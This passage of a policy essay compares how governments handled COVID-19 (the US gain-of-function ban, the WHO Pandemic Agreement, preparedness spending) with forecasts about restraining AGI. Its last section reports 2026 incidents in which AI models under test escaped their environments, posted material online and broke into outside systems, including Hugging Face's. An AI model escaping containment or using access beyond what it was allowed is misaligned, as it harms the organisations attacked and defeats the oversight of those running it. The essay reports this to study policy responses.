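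*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) forbids federal agencies to fund work that makes a pathogen more dangerous in any of seven ways, if the work could also have serious consequences for society. These include making it spread more easily, helping it evade immunity and reviving an extinct pathogen. If a project only might have such a result, an independent board must first confirm that it does not meet the definition of forbidden work. Scientists who fail to recognise and report forbidden work can lose federal funding for up to five years. Cobb (2026) notes in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier rules applied to a limited list of pathogens, while this one depends on the possible consequences of the research. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*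 (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition.

The prohibition covers only federal money. According to a footnote, only new legislation could stop all such research in the United States. The policy leaves privately funded work to a committee of officials. An institution that takes federal money must report any such work it does with other funds. One that takes none is "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent checks, and may find it harder to get federal money later if it does not.

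The policy was also not fully in force by early December 2026. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported a planned start in mid-November, but the policy gives agencies 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to issue detailed guidance. The 2025 suspension continues until they have done so and the review system exists. In August, NIH asked for comments on a separate draft policy on laboratory safety, which would extend rules written nearly fifty years ago for recombinant DNA to all biological hazards (NIH, 2026).

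Other countries have mostly not followed the United States. The virologist Wain-Hobson wrote in *Caring, the problem within* that Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia had not reacted to Trump's order. China has required official approval for high-risk biotechnology research since 2021, under a general biosecurity law, but has not banned gain-of-function work. The American policy encourages a worldwide halt but offers other governments nothing in return.

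### Whether a ban was a fair test

Soares assumes that a ban was an obviously good policy that governments failed to adopt, though he added in brackets that people who understand biological risk might name better goals. The commenter who discussed practice runs vaguely recalled that leading biosecurity specialists had not concentrated on a ban because they saw easier ways to make progress. In *advice on communicating in and around the biosecurity policy*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant wanted advocates to stress the subject's urgency and stop implying that it was simple or that they "Would Just Ban All GOF".

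Reactions to the 2026 policy are stronger evidence. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch organised an open letter about the dangers of this research in 2014 and has argued for tighter control ever since. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes him as saying that officials could apply the rules in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought the policy aimed to discourage all kinds of research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reported similar fears that the ban would leave the country less prepared for the next outbreak.

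So a government that did not ban the research in 2021 was roughly following the advice of much of the field, as it had on masks in March 2020. But unlike with masks, many of these advisers had a personal stake, because the people who best understand the experiments are often those who carry them out, or whose students and colleagues do. A minister who hears from them that the work is safe and valuable can't easily tell how much of that advice reflects expertise and how much reflects self-interest. AI has the same problem, since many of the people who best understand the most powerful systems work for the companies that sell them.

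Lipsitch's complaint also shows why a ban is hard to write, because much ordinary microbiology changes what a microbe can do. The 2026 definition includes making a pathogen resistant to treatment, which presumably explains why so many tuberculosis projects are on the list. The definition excludes work without serious consequences for society, and reviewers may also weigh the benefits of new medicines, so two careful reviewers could reach opposite conclusions about the same proposal. Scientists first classify their own projects, and the board may audit up to a quarter of those declared harmless. Anyone who bans AGI development will likewise have to decide which programs count, though a limit on computing power would at least be measurable.

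Soares credited the people who had tried to change pandemic policy with "valiant effort". A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that nobody in the discussion had named a single campaign or policy paper. The same reader had worked in Britain during the pandemic and got the impression that policy was easy to influence and that too few people were trying. A commenter on Soares's LessWrong post knew of no effective altruist project aimed at gain-of-function research, and guessed that the movement had spent more hours on recruiting than on trying to get it banned. A few scientists, including Lipsitch and Wain-Hobson, did campaign against it, but they had far fewer resources than a large lobby.

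If hardly anyone asked for a ban, its absence tells us little about how governments respond when people do ask. Suppose a serious campaign would have had a 40% chance of success, but there was only a 20% chance that anyone would run one. The chance of a ban would then have been only 8%, even though governments were fairly open to persuasion.

A commenter, Vaniver, thought this made things worse. He considered a ban obviously good policy, so if experienced people had judged it not worth attempting, they were unlikely to get what they needed on AI. Another commenter, Mau, agreed that failure at something easy is some evidence of failure at something hard, but thought it was far from proof that policy could not help. Mau seems right. Effective altruists may also have neglected the ban because they were busy with AI. A third commenter, LawrenceC, said that at every effective altruism conference,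 far more people were interested in AI policy than in policy on biological risks.

The biological ban was also not as clearly the easier task as Soares suggests. NIH had funded the research for decades, had a large say in which projects counted as dangerous, and was not used to taking advice from outsiders. The researchers had careers at stake, while most voters had never heard of the subject. A small group that cares intensely will often defeat a large one that barely cares, even when the small group is poor. When Soares wrote, AI had no comparable agency defending it in Washington, a ban would have directly hurt only a few companies, and ordinary people already found AI frightening.

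On balance, his ranking still looks correct. The government was paying for gain-of-function research, so presidents were able to stop the funding in 2014 and again in 2025 without a vote in Congress. Private companies pay for most AI development, so to stop them a president would need new laws, and then the agreement of other countries that have their own AI companies.

### The dispute over the virus's origin

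Nobody has established whether the virus came from an animal or from a laboratory. Officials' beliefs about its origin mattered more for policy. Fabian Schimpf argued in a comment on Soares's post that governments had behaved consistently, because if they thought people had caught the virus from animals, they had seen no warning shot about laboratories and had no reason to ban anything. Someone else expected that strong technical evidence of a laboratory origin would lead to significant action.

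Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares at MIRI, answered that a belief in natural origin could not excuse governments, because they were also neglecting investment in vaccines, which protect people against both natural and artificial viruses. He also argued that it takes little imagination to get from a virus that may have leaked to one that certainly did, and much more to get from the kind of AI system that might cause an early accident to a superintelligence with goals of its own. He concluded that a government that fails at the first will also fail at the second. When Schimpf mentioned earlier outbreaks that could have served as warnings, Bensinger said that this was even worse, because "We're already playing in Easy Mode here."

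Schimpf replied that someone who doesn't know a game has started will play badly at any difficulty. He still hoped that governments were failing to see the problem and would be able to act once they saw it. Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, expected people to explain away AI accidents too, for instance by blaming a wicked chief executive.

Later events partly support Schimpf. On 18 April 2025 the White House published a web page declaring that the virus had come from a laboratory, and Trump signed his order 17 days later. So a government that believed in the warning shot did act on it. But the scientific evidence had changed little since 2022, and the main change was who was in office. Bensinger's answer about AI therefore still deserves serious consideration, because a government may need to want to believe a warning before it acts, and it will be harder to make a government want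 to believe in a danger less familiar than a virus.

### Failing at an easy task and succeeding at a harder one

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, offered what he considered the only viable reply to Soares. He argued that governments are big, diverse and strange, that one can be competent at a hard task and incompetent at an easier one, and that COVID-19 was a single example and not overwhelming evidence. He thought there might still be a 10% chance of getting a government to behave sanely about AGI. He asked for examples of governments doing well at something harder than the pandemic, and tentatively suggested the ban on biological weapons.

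Other commenters added the limits on nuclear weapons, the ban on chemical weapons, and the phase-out of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Mau thought that slowing the spread of nuclear weapons had been harder than banning gain-of-function research would be, since many governments badly want a bomb. If so, governments have failed at the easier task despite largely succeeding at the harder one, which is enough for Kokotajlo's reply to hold.

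The examples are less encouraging about AI itself. Kaj Sotala remembered the researcher Anders Sandberg concluding, roughly, that things are easy to ban if few people want them much. LawrenceC added that AI research is more useful than many military technologies that governments have failed to ban, and that it earns money while weapons cost money to maintain. By Sandberg's rule, gain-of-function research should have been easy to ban, and AGI should be very hard to ban.

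Some invented numbers illustrate what Soares and Kokotajlo disagree about. Suppose that someone in 2020 gave governments a 50% chance of banning gain-of-function research and a 10% chance of restraining AGI. If any government able to restrain AGI, the harder task, could also ban gain-of-function research, then failure to ban it reduces the 10% to zero. If success at the two tasks is independent, the estimate stays at 10%. Someone who finds these views equally plausible ends up at 5%, so Soares's evidence halves their estimate, which is a large change for one case.

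LawrenceC's other main reason for hope was that the American government treats AI as a matter of national security. Even a government that does not really care about preventing pandemics might care about a threat to the nation, and might listen to experts about it. The day after Soares's post, the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. A participant in a later discussion thought this should settle the matter, since Washington had never done anything as drastic about gain-of-function research. Kulveit also expected governments to react to AI, though he did not promise that the reaction would be helpful. He argued that COVID-19 was terrible for people but made governments relatively stronger, so dangerous biology never looked like a threat to the state, whereas AI might.

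That last doubt is the weak point of the national security argument. A commenter called quanticle asked what good it would do for the United States to beat China to building an unfriendly AI. Another recalled that when physicists warned Western governments about the atomic bomb, the governments took them seriously and built one. Officials who treat a technology as a security matter want it before their rivals have it. This can justify keeping chips from a rival, but it gives little reason to stop development at home.

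Other critics thought Soares was looking at the wrong audience. Rohin Shah and the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger said they hoped warning shots would influence the companies building AI. Thomas Larsen put the chance of a warning shot below 10%. If one came, he gave an 80% chance that society would put more resources into alignment and become more cautious, and a 70% chance that this response would be enough. His estimates imply at most a 5.6% chance that a warning shot would occur and lead to a sufficient response. Habryka wanted to bet against the 80% estimate.

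The forecaster Eli Lifland estimated the chance that warning shots would turn a default disaster into a good outcome:

0.75 × 0.50 × 0.35 × 0.05 ≈ 0.66%.

The factors are the chances that at least one warning shot occurs, that people concerned about AI have a good plan ready, that they have enough influence to get it carried out, and that the plan then makes the difference. Lifland thought 0.66% was pretty high for something that might affect the risk from AI. He was far more confident than Larsen that warnings would come, but far less confident that the response would be enough. Soares's evidence bears mostly on the third factor, influence, which Lifland put at 35%. Even if governments did everything such people asked, Lifland's total would rise only to about 1.9%, because he doubts that the best available plan would work.

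### The 2025 order as evidence

Trump's order came two and a half years after Soares's post, and it counts against Soares's argument to some extent. The American government stopped funding research he had called recklessly foolish, in large part because of the pandemic. Richard Ngo had pointed out in 2021 that opponents of the research had already won a ban once, but that it hadn't lasted. They have now won a second ban, with a broader definition of the research it covers and heavier penalties.

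Soares wanted the world to coordinate, however, and this is one country withdrawing its own money. The order also came more than five years after the WHO declared a pandemic, and the detailed rules may come nearly seven years after that declaration. Sammy Martin's Morituri Nolumus Mori effect operated within weeks because people in March 2020 feared for their own lives and hospitals. Nobody had the same immediate reason to fear a laboratory. A response after five years might still be useful if an AI takeoff lasted a decade, but it would come too late if the takeoff lasted one or two years.

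The change did not come about in the way Soares or his critics expected. He had discussed whether effective altruists would gain influence as they became more senior. Wain-Hobson wrote that it took 13 years to "crack" the problem, and that the movement came "from a most unexpected quarter". Specialists had worked patiently for the 2024 policy, but after the election Trump scrapped it a day before it was due to begin. His first administration had ended the earlier pause, so the ban did not follow from any settled Republican view of science. The research became a partisan issue after 2020, when many Republicans came to believe that the virus had leaked from a Chinese laboratory with American funding.

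Wei Dai had feared that AI risk would become partisan and that partisanship would block a response. With gain-of-function research, partisanship produced a response, but a crude one. The administration suspended tuberculosis projects along with riskier work. SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026) describes a related case from October, when NIH restarted a network for studying new diseases but forbade it to look for new viruses in wild animals, which researchers considered at odds with its purpose. A partisan ban is also easy to undo. The 2014 pause lasted 38 months, and a president who takes office in January 2029 could cancel the present policy as easily as Trump cancelled Biden's. Suspending one biology grant for three years and then restoring it does little damage, but a three-year pause in AI development might leave developers with better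 chips and a strong wish to catch up.

The case also helps to choose between the rules drawn from the testing failure. Ngo expected governments to impose expensive, poorly targeted restrictions on new technology, and the 2025 order looks much like that. But the narrower rule, that agencies keep using their existing powers as usual until somebody makes them stop, explains more of the history. NIH kept funding the research through the pandemic and stopped when a president told it to. Privately funded research continued because no agency had the power to forbid it, and AI development is mostly privately funded.

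Using the invented figures above, someone who counted the ban as a full success would now put the chance of restraining AGI at 15%, compared with 5% after a failure. The United States has done perhaps half of what Soares asked for. The midpoint of the two estimates is 10%, the same as the starting estimate in 2020.

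## The WHO Pandemic Agreement and spending on preparedness

Unlike the American ban on gain-of-function research, restraining AGI would require governments to agree with one another. The closest example from the aftermath of COVID-19 is the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO's member countries adopted at the World Health Assembly in May 2025. By early December 2026 no country had been able to sign it, because governments were still arguing over an annex about sharing viruses and vaccines.

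### Negotiations from 2021 to 2025

In March 2021 the leaders of more than twenty countries, including Britain, France and Germany, published a joint call for a pandemic treaty. The leaders of the United States, China and Russia did not sign it. The World Health Assembly launched negotiations that December, at the second special session in its history. According to Think Global Health, WHO members had previously negotiated only two binding health accords, the International Health Regulations and a convention on tobacco.

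The main dispute was between countries that make vaccines and those that don't. Poorer governments had watched rich ones bypass COVAX in 2021, and they wanted a guaranteed share of the next vaccine and the know-how to make it themselves. Rich governments wanted laboratories everywhere to share new viruses quickly, but opposed rules that would force drug companies to hand over technology. Negotiators missed their May 2024 deadline with about a third of the draft unsettled. By then all 49 Republican senators had written to President Biden demanding that he withdraw American support, partly because they thought the agreement would infringe American sovereignty.

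After President Trump announced in January 2025 that the United States would leave the WHO, American delegates stopped attending the negotiations. Greenup, Morich and colleagues (2025) report in *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* that some observers thought their absence had made the other delegations more constructive. But rich countries, now led by Germany, still resisted binding rules on technology transfer, according to Third World Resurgence. Negotiators settled that dispute by adding a footnote to define technology transfer "as mutually agreed" as "willingly undertaken".

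Slovakia, whose prime minister objected that the agreement violated national sovereignty, unexpectedly forced a vote in committee. The committee approved the agreement 124 to 0, with 11 countries abstaining, including Russia, Iran, Israel, Italy and Poland. The full Assembly adopted it by consensus the next day, 20 May 2025.

### Duties and compliance

The agreement would legally bind the countries that ratify it, but most of its duties let them decide how much to do. The official text (WHO, 2025) requires each country to make and carry out plans to prevent and detect outbreaks, "subject to the availability of resources". Each country must also strengthen its drug regulator and monitor its own readiness.

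The articles on sharing are even looser. During a pandemic, each government "shall consider" setting aside some of its vaccines, tests or treatments for countries that lack them ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025), so a government that considers this and decides against it has complied.

Under the agreement's most concrete promise, participating manufacturers must give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of what they produce during a pandemic, donating at least 10% of production and selling the rest at affordable prices. Companies made about 11 billion doses of COVID-19 vaccine in 2021, and 20% of that would have been 2.2 billion doses, more than twice what COVAX delivered that year. But the rule applies only to companies that sign contracts with the WHO, and governments have not yet agreed on the terms.

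The WHO Pandemic Agreement does not provide for inspections. Countries will report on themselves, and a "non-punitive" review body will make recommendations that they can ignore. Disputes go to arbitration only if the countries involved agree. The agreement also expressly denies the WHO any power to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccination, a power that many opponents had feared it would grant.

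Negotiators had started with something stronger. The first full draft, which WHO circulated in February 2023, shows what they gave up.

| Subject | Draft, February 2023 | Adopted text, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending at home | At least 5% of health spending | "Maintain or increase" funding as necessary |
| Aid to poorer countries | A share of GDP, with the figure left blank | No figure |
| Outbreaks | Rapid access for WHO teams | No such duty |
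| Checking readiness | Countries should review one another | Countries assess themselves |
| Breaches | Procedures to address non-compliance | Non-binding recommendations |
| Patents | Support for temporary waivers | Encouragement to lower or forgo royalties |
| Altering pathogens | International standards for laboratories that make them more dangerous | General laboratory safety measures |
| Production for the WHO | 20%, half of it donated | A target of 20%, with at least 10% donated |
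| Ratifications needed | 30 | 60 |

The promise of vaccines survived almost intact because poorer countries cared about it most. No large group of governments pushed as hard for outside checks on its own performance. In February 2024, Schwalbe, Hannon and Lehtimaki objected in *The new pandemic treaty* that health ministries would monitor their own compliance, while treaties on human rights and nuclear weapons use outside reports and site visits. They warned that the treaty would be "a well meaning piece of paper" without a robust way to check compliance, which the adopted text does not provide.

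### The annex on pathogens and benefits

The annex is meant to set the terms of an exchange. A laboratory that found a dangerous new virus would quickly share samples and the genetic sequence, and companies that used them would owe something in return, such as money or vaccines. Rich countries want the samples and sequences, and poorer countries want what the companies would owe, so neither group will agree to one part before the other is settled. Countries can't sign the agreement until the Assembly has adopted the annex.

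Negotiators were supposed to finish by May 2026, but the Assembly gave them another year. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, compares the two proposals they discussed that July. The African countries would let each country keep control of its samples and raw data, and would bind users by contract from the start. The European Union would build on existing laboratories and databases, with more flexible terms. It fears that strict contracts would slow research and lead companies to avoid the system.

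James Love, who runs a group that campaigns on access to medicines, thinks the exchange gives poorer countries little leverage because a company can often get a virus or its sequence elsewhere (Love 2026, *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*). Moderna designed its vaccine from a genome that anyone could download, which supports his point. He wants governments to enforce vaccine sharing when they authorize and buy vaccines, because a company can't avoid that step.

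*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that negotiators were still discussing in September 2026 which pathogens the annex should cover. Delegates told Ramakrishnan that the mood was good and they saw no reason to rush. After another round ended on 13 November, member states still intended to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). In October the UN General Assembly had passed a non-binding declaration on pandemics by 153 votes to 3, with the United States, Israel and Argentina against (The Rio Times, *Argentina Among 3 to Reject UN Pandemic Declaration*, 2026).

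### The health regulations and the American withdrawal

Governments had more success amending the International Health Regulations, the existing rules on reporting outbreaks. They agreed on the changes in June 2024, and the changes took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025. The amendments add a level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and set up a committee to promote compliance. They also create a mechanism to help countries find money, though it has no fund of its own.

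This speed is partly due to a rule that amendments to the regulations bind every member that does not reject them in time. A distracted or divided government is therefore bound by default, whereas it is not bound by the Pandemic Agreement until it ratifies. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025.

The United States also left the WHO on 22 January 2026. Trump had started the withdrawal in 2020, Biden cancelled it on his first day in office, and Trump restarted it on the first day of his second term. The official announcement, CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026), attributes the decision to the WHO's "mishandling of the COVID-19 pandemic", its failure to reform and the political influence of its members.

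Before it withdrew from the WHO, the United States paid an average of $111 million a year in dues and about $570 million more in voluntary contributions, according to WDEF's *US completes withdrawal from World Health Organization*. CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt* puts this at about a fifth of the WHO's budget and says that the country left $278 million unpaid. Associated Press' *US completes withdrawal from World Health Organization* (2026) reported that US officials had not yet worked out how to replace lost access to other countries' data, which could give early warning of a new pandemic.

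No other country has filled the gap. The WHO cut its budget for 2026 and 2027 by 21%, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, and lost about a quarter of its staff (林, *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票*, 2026). China had promised an extra $500 million over five years, but 17 months later there was no public record of any payment. The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026) found that China now owes the largest dues of any member but still gives little beyond them.

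### What preparedness would cost and what governments paid

In 2021 an expert panel appointed by the G20 asked governments for an extra $15 billion a year in international funding for pandemic preparedness. The World Bank and the WHO estimated in 2022 that an adequate system would cost $31.1 billion a year, and that poorer countries would need at least $10.5 billion a year in additional foreign funding.

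These sums are small compared with the $13.8 trillion in output that the International Monetary Fund expected the world to lose to COVID-19 by the end of 2024. Preparing for another such loss easily passes Alexander's test for precautions. If a pandemic as costly as COVID-19 comes once in fifty years, the expected loss is $276 billion a year. The extra $10.5 billion would then pay for itself by preventing 4% of that loss, even without counting deaths.

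The 5% rule in the 2023 draft was much less sensible. The world spent about $9.8 trillion on health in 2021, so 5% would have been about $490 billion a year, nearly sixteen times the estimate by the World Bank and the WHO. The rule covered a wider range of spending than the estimate did, but negotiators still had good reason to drop it. They did not replace it with a smaller figure.

The main new source of money is the Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank set up in 2022. By early 2025 it had awarded about $885 million to projects in 75 countries, or roughly $400 million a year, which is about 4% of the $10.5 billion gap. The Fund says its grants attracted several times as much from governments and development banks, though some of that money might have come anyway.

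In September 2021 the Biden administration proposed to spend $65.3 billion over seven to ten years on vaccines, tests and early warning, and compared the plan to the Apollo programme. The proposed spending was about 1.4% of the $4.6 trillion that Congress had approved for pandemic response and relief. The next spring the administration asked for $88 billion. Congress funded neither plan. The largest exception was Project NextGen, a $5 billion programme for better COVID-19 vaccines and treatments, which officials paid for in 2023 with leftover emergency money.

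This spending had a campaign behind it, unlike the gain-of-function ban. Guarding Against Pandemics, a group linked to effective altruism and funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, lobbied Congress for $30 billion. The group had professional lobbyists, and drug companies stood to gain from its proposals. Congress still approved very little of the money, and the group lost its backer when his exchange collapsed in late 2022.

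In March 2025 the American health department cancelled about $11.4 billion in pandemic-era grants, mostly to state and local health departments, though courts blocked part of the cut. In May it cancelled contracts worth $766 million with Moderna for an mRNA vaccine against bird flu. In August it began to wind down 22 more mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that mRNA vaccines fail to protect effectively against respiratory infections. Their protection against infection does fade within months, but they still prevented a great many deaths, and no other method had produced a vaccine design within two days of a genome becoming available. *US Proposal To Eliminate PAHO Funding Raises Alarm Over Health Security* (Samantaroy, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the administration also proposed to stop funding the Pan American Health Organization.

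Yudkowsky's first cause of inadequacy, that nobody gains by solving the problem, explains this pattern well. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters reward politicians for spending on relief after natural disasters but not on preparation. They estimated that a dollar of preparation prevents about $15 of later damage.

### A weak treaty or a quick one

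On a pessimistic reading, about 15 million deaths in two years led to a weak treaty and a short burst of spending. Chatham House's *The Pandemic Agreement may weaken, rather than strengthen multilateralism* (2025) comes close to this view. It estimates that the negotiations cost over $200 million and says the text avoids binding commitments on vaccine access, finance and accountability. Governments lost interest as the emergency receded, and many voters no longer wanted to hear about pandemics.

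A more favourable reading is that governments adopted a treaty within about four years of the first proposals, without the WHO's largest funder. CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO* quotes a supporter who called it "a spot of light in an otherwise dark geopolitical environment". By comparison, diplomats spent nine years negotiating the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which took another twelve to come into force.

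Other treaties have been quicker. The tobacco convention took less than three years from the first formal session to adoption, even though there was no emergency, and came into force 21 months later. Governments adopted a convention on warning one another about nuclear accidents five months after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. If the Assembly adopts the pathogen annex in May 2027 and ratification then takes as long as it did for the tobacco convention, the Pandemic Agreement will take effect in early 2029, nine years after COVID-19 appeared.

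The Pandemic Agreement's contents are a bigger problem than its speed. In 2022, Steven Hoffman and colleagues reviewed 224 studies of international treaties and found that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, except in trade and finance. Enforcement was the only feature of treaty design that seemed to make a difference, and the Pandemic Agreement has almost no enforcement.

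Supporters could reply that weak treaties are sometimes strengthened later. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer set no limits on any chemical, but two years later governments added the Montreal Protocol, which set limits and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. The Pandemic Agreement also allows later protocols, but it has no sponsor comparable to the United States, which pushed for the ozone rules and whose chemical companies expected to sell the substitutes.

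The pessimistic reading therefore seems more accurate so far, but the budgets are better evidence for it than the treaty is. Nearly two hundred governments were trying to agree in advance on how to divide scarce vaccines, and we would expect even fairly competent governments to struggle with that. But Congress also declined to pay for the country's own laboratories and vaccine research within two years of the worst pandemic in a century. That is much easier, because it needs no foreign agreement, costs little, benefits domestic companies and protects the country that pays.

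### Fewer countries and stronger rivals

Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas drew early lessons for extreme risks in *Apocalypse Now?* (2020). They treat a disaster as the product of a hazard (such as a virus) and a society's vulnerability and exposure to it. They used COVID-19 to refine this model and to examine why international law and institutions had fallen short. Most of the Pandemic Agreement aims to reduce vulnerability, for example by strengthening hospitals and laboratories. Agreements to restrain AGI would have to act on the hazard, and the Pandemic Agreement's few provisions that do so, such as those on laboratory safety, are among its vaguest.

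An AI treaty would have a large advantage because far fewer governments would need to agree to it. If 190 governments each have a 98% chance of accepting a text and decide independently, the chance that all of them accept is only about 2%. Two governments would have the same chance of success if each were only 15% likely to accept. An agreement between the United States and China would not need the consent of countries such as Slovakia, and it could cover most of the companies now close to building AGI.

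But the Pandemic Agreement can still do some good without the United States, because better disease surveillance in Kenya or Brazil still protects people. An agreement to restrain AGI would achieve very little if either the United States or China stayed out. The reward for cheating would also be much larger, because a government that secretly kept building AGI might gain a decisive military advantage, while one that neglects its duties under the Pandemic Agreement just saves some money.

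Self-reporting would therefore be useless for AI, and the two governments would need inspections. Rivals have sometimes accepted inspections that allies would not have bothered with, because each side had a strong reason to check on the other. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and to let each other's inspectors watch. They destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of breaking it.

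## Government responses to AI from 2022 to 2026, compared with the forecasts

Governments have now made enough AI policy to check the pessimists' forecasts against. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and within a year presidents and prime ministers were discussing the dangers of AI in public. The best-known forecasts all predate the release, so nobody could have adjusted them to fit what followed.

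### Five forecasts

Yudkowsky's forecast was the most specific. In his September 2021 debate with Ngo, he thought it more likely than not that any single government would react to AGI in advance no better than it had prepared for pandemics before 2020. He allowed that two governments might hold "a high-level discussion between two cabinet officials".

In a later session between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of AI, compared AI with biological weapons. The treaty banning those weapons has no verification system because, he said, the great powers didn't care much about them. Treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons did include verification, and it worked. Shulman said the AI equivalent of the biological weapons treaty would be "a nice unenforced statement of AI safety principles", which governments would sign while all building AGI anyway. Yudkowsky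 called this "INCREDIBLY PLAUSIBLE".

In *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, Sammy Martin imagined a couple of years of neglect, then sudden bans that came either just before the crisis or just too late. Ngo's rule was that governments readily restrict new technology, though he did not offer this as his main prediction. Soares wrote in October 2022 that warning shots probably wouldn't change much.

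### Laws in Europe and the United States

The European Commission, the European Union's executive, had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, five months before Yudkowsky made his forecast. The first draft had no rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT. Legislators added some during the negotiations, although France, Germany and Italy resisted because they did not want to burden their own AI companies. The Act became law in 2024. Companies that make the most powerful models must now assess and reduce serious risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales.

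The EU has also retreated from its original timetable for regulating AI. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the deadline for meeting the rules on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, the deadline moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The delay matters less for AGI, because it affects ordinary uses of AI and leaves the duties on the most powerful models in place.

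American federal policy has swung back and forth. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report their safety tests of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which was more than any existing model had used. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. That summer, Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

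Several states have passed their own AI laws anyway. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a strict bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models. A year later he signed a milder one, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects employee whistleblowers. A similar New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. Illinois passed its own version in July 2026, which will require an independent audit of large developers every year from 2028.

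Governments passed these laws before any AI had caused a catastrophe, which is evidence against the forecast that they would do nothing. But the laws mostly require companies to write things down, and none limits how capable a model may be. The penalties are also small. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, and the main duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, so the fine would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. That would do little to deter a company that expected to earn billions from a risky model.

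### The United States and China

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the United States, China and 26 other countries signed a declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Later summits and new national safety institutes have produced more promises and many useful tests, but no power to stop a company from building an AI system.

American and Chinese officials also met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This goes beyond Yudkowsky's two cabinet officials, since presidents outrank them. But the statement is a few lines long, provides no way to check compliance, and covers a decision that neither government wanted to hand to a machine.

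Each country has spent far more effort on getting ahead. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules over the next two years. Trump then loosened them, and in December 2025 he said that Nvidia, the leading chip designer, could sell China one of its more powerful chips if the American government got a quarter of the revenue. Someone who saw AGI as a threat to everybody would not have allowed the sales in exchange for a share of the revenue, and someone who saw it only as a contest probably wouldn't have either, so the policy looks like part of an ordinary trade dispute. No agreement between the two countries limits the AI systems that either may build.

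### The breaches of summer 2026 as a warning shot

The best test so far of how governments respond to an AI accident began on 21 July 2026. OpenAI disclosed that day that, while being tested for hacking ability, its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a significant security incident" (Fatimah 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). The day before, OpenAI had described a separate case in which it paused a model that had escaped its test environment and posted material online.

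Other AI companies had the same problem. Anthropic said that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations, and Meta made a similar admission. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had some indication of trouble before the Hugging Face attack.

The European Commission had the clearest legal authority to respond, and it gained its enforcement powers twelve days after OpenAI's announcement. In October its AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". Euronews' *EU’s AI rules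 face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) was the first to report the requests, on 14 October, twelve weeks after the initial disclosure.

In early December the European Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that it may open formal investigations in December or January. It is doubtful that the Commission can punish anyone, because the AI Act exempts research and the breaches happened during tests. People familiar with the case say the Commission could treat the breaches as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, notes that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to such a failure.

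If the lawyers are right, the strictest AI law in the world doesn't apply at the stage that worries the pessimists most, before a system goes on sale. The exemption would be a serious gap in any attempt to restrain AGI, because a sufficiently capable system could do its damage before anyone decides to sell it, as these models did on a small scale. The exemption makes sense for most other products, because a drug or a car that never leaves the laboratory can't hurt the public.

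Supporters of a halt to AI development have published criteria for a warning shot that would lead governments to act, and the breaches meet some of those criteria.

| Criterion | The breaches of summer 2026 |
|---|---|
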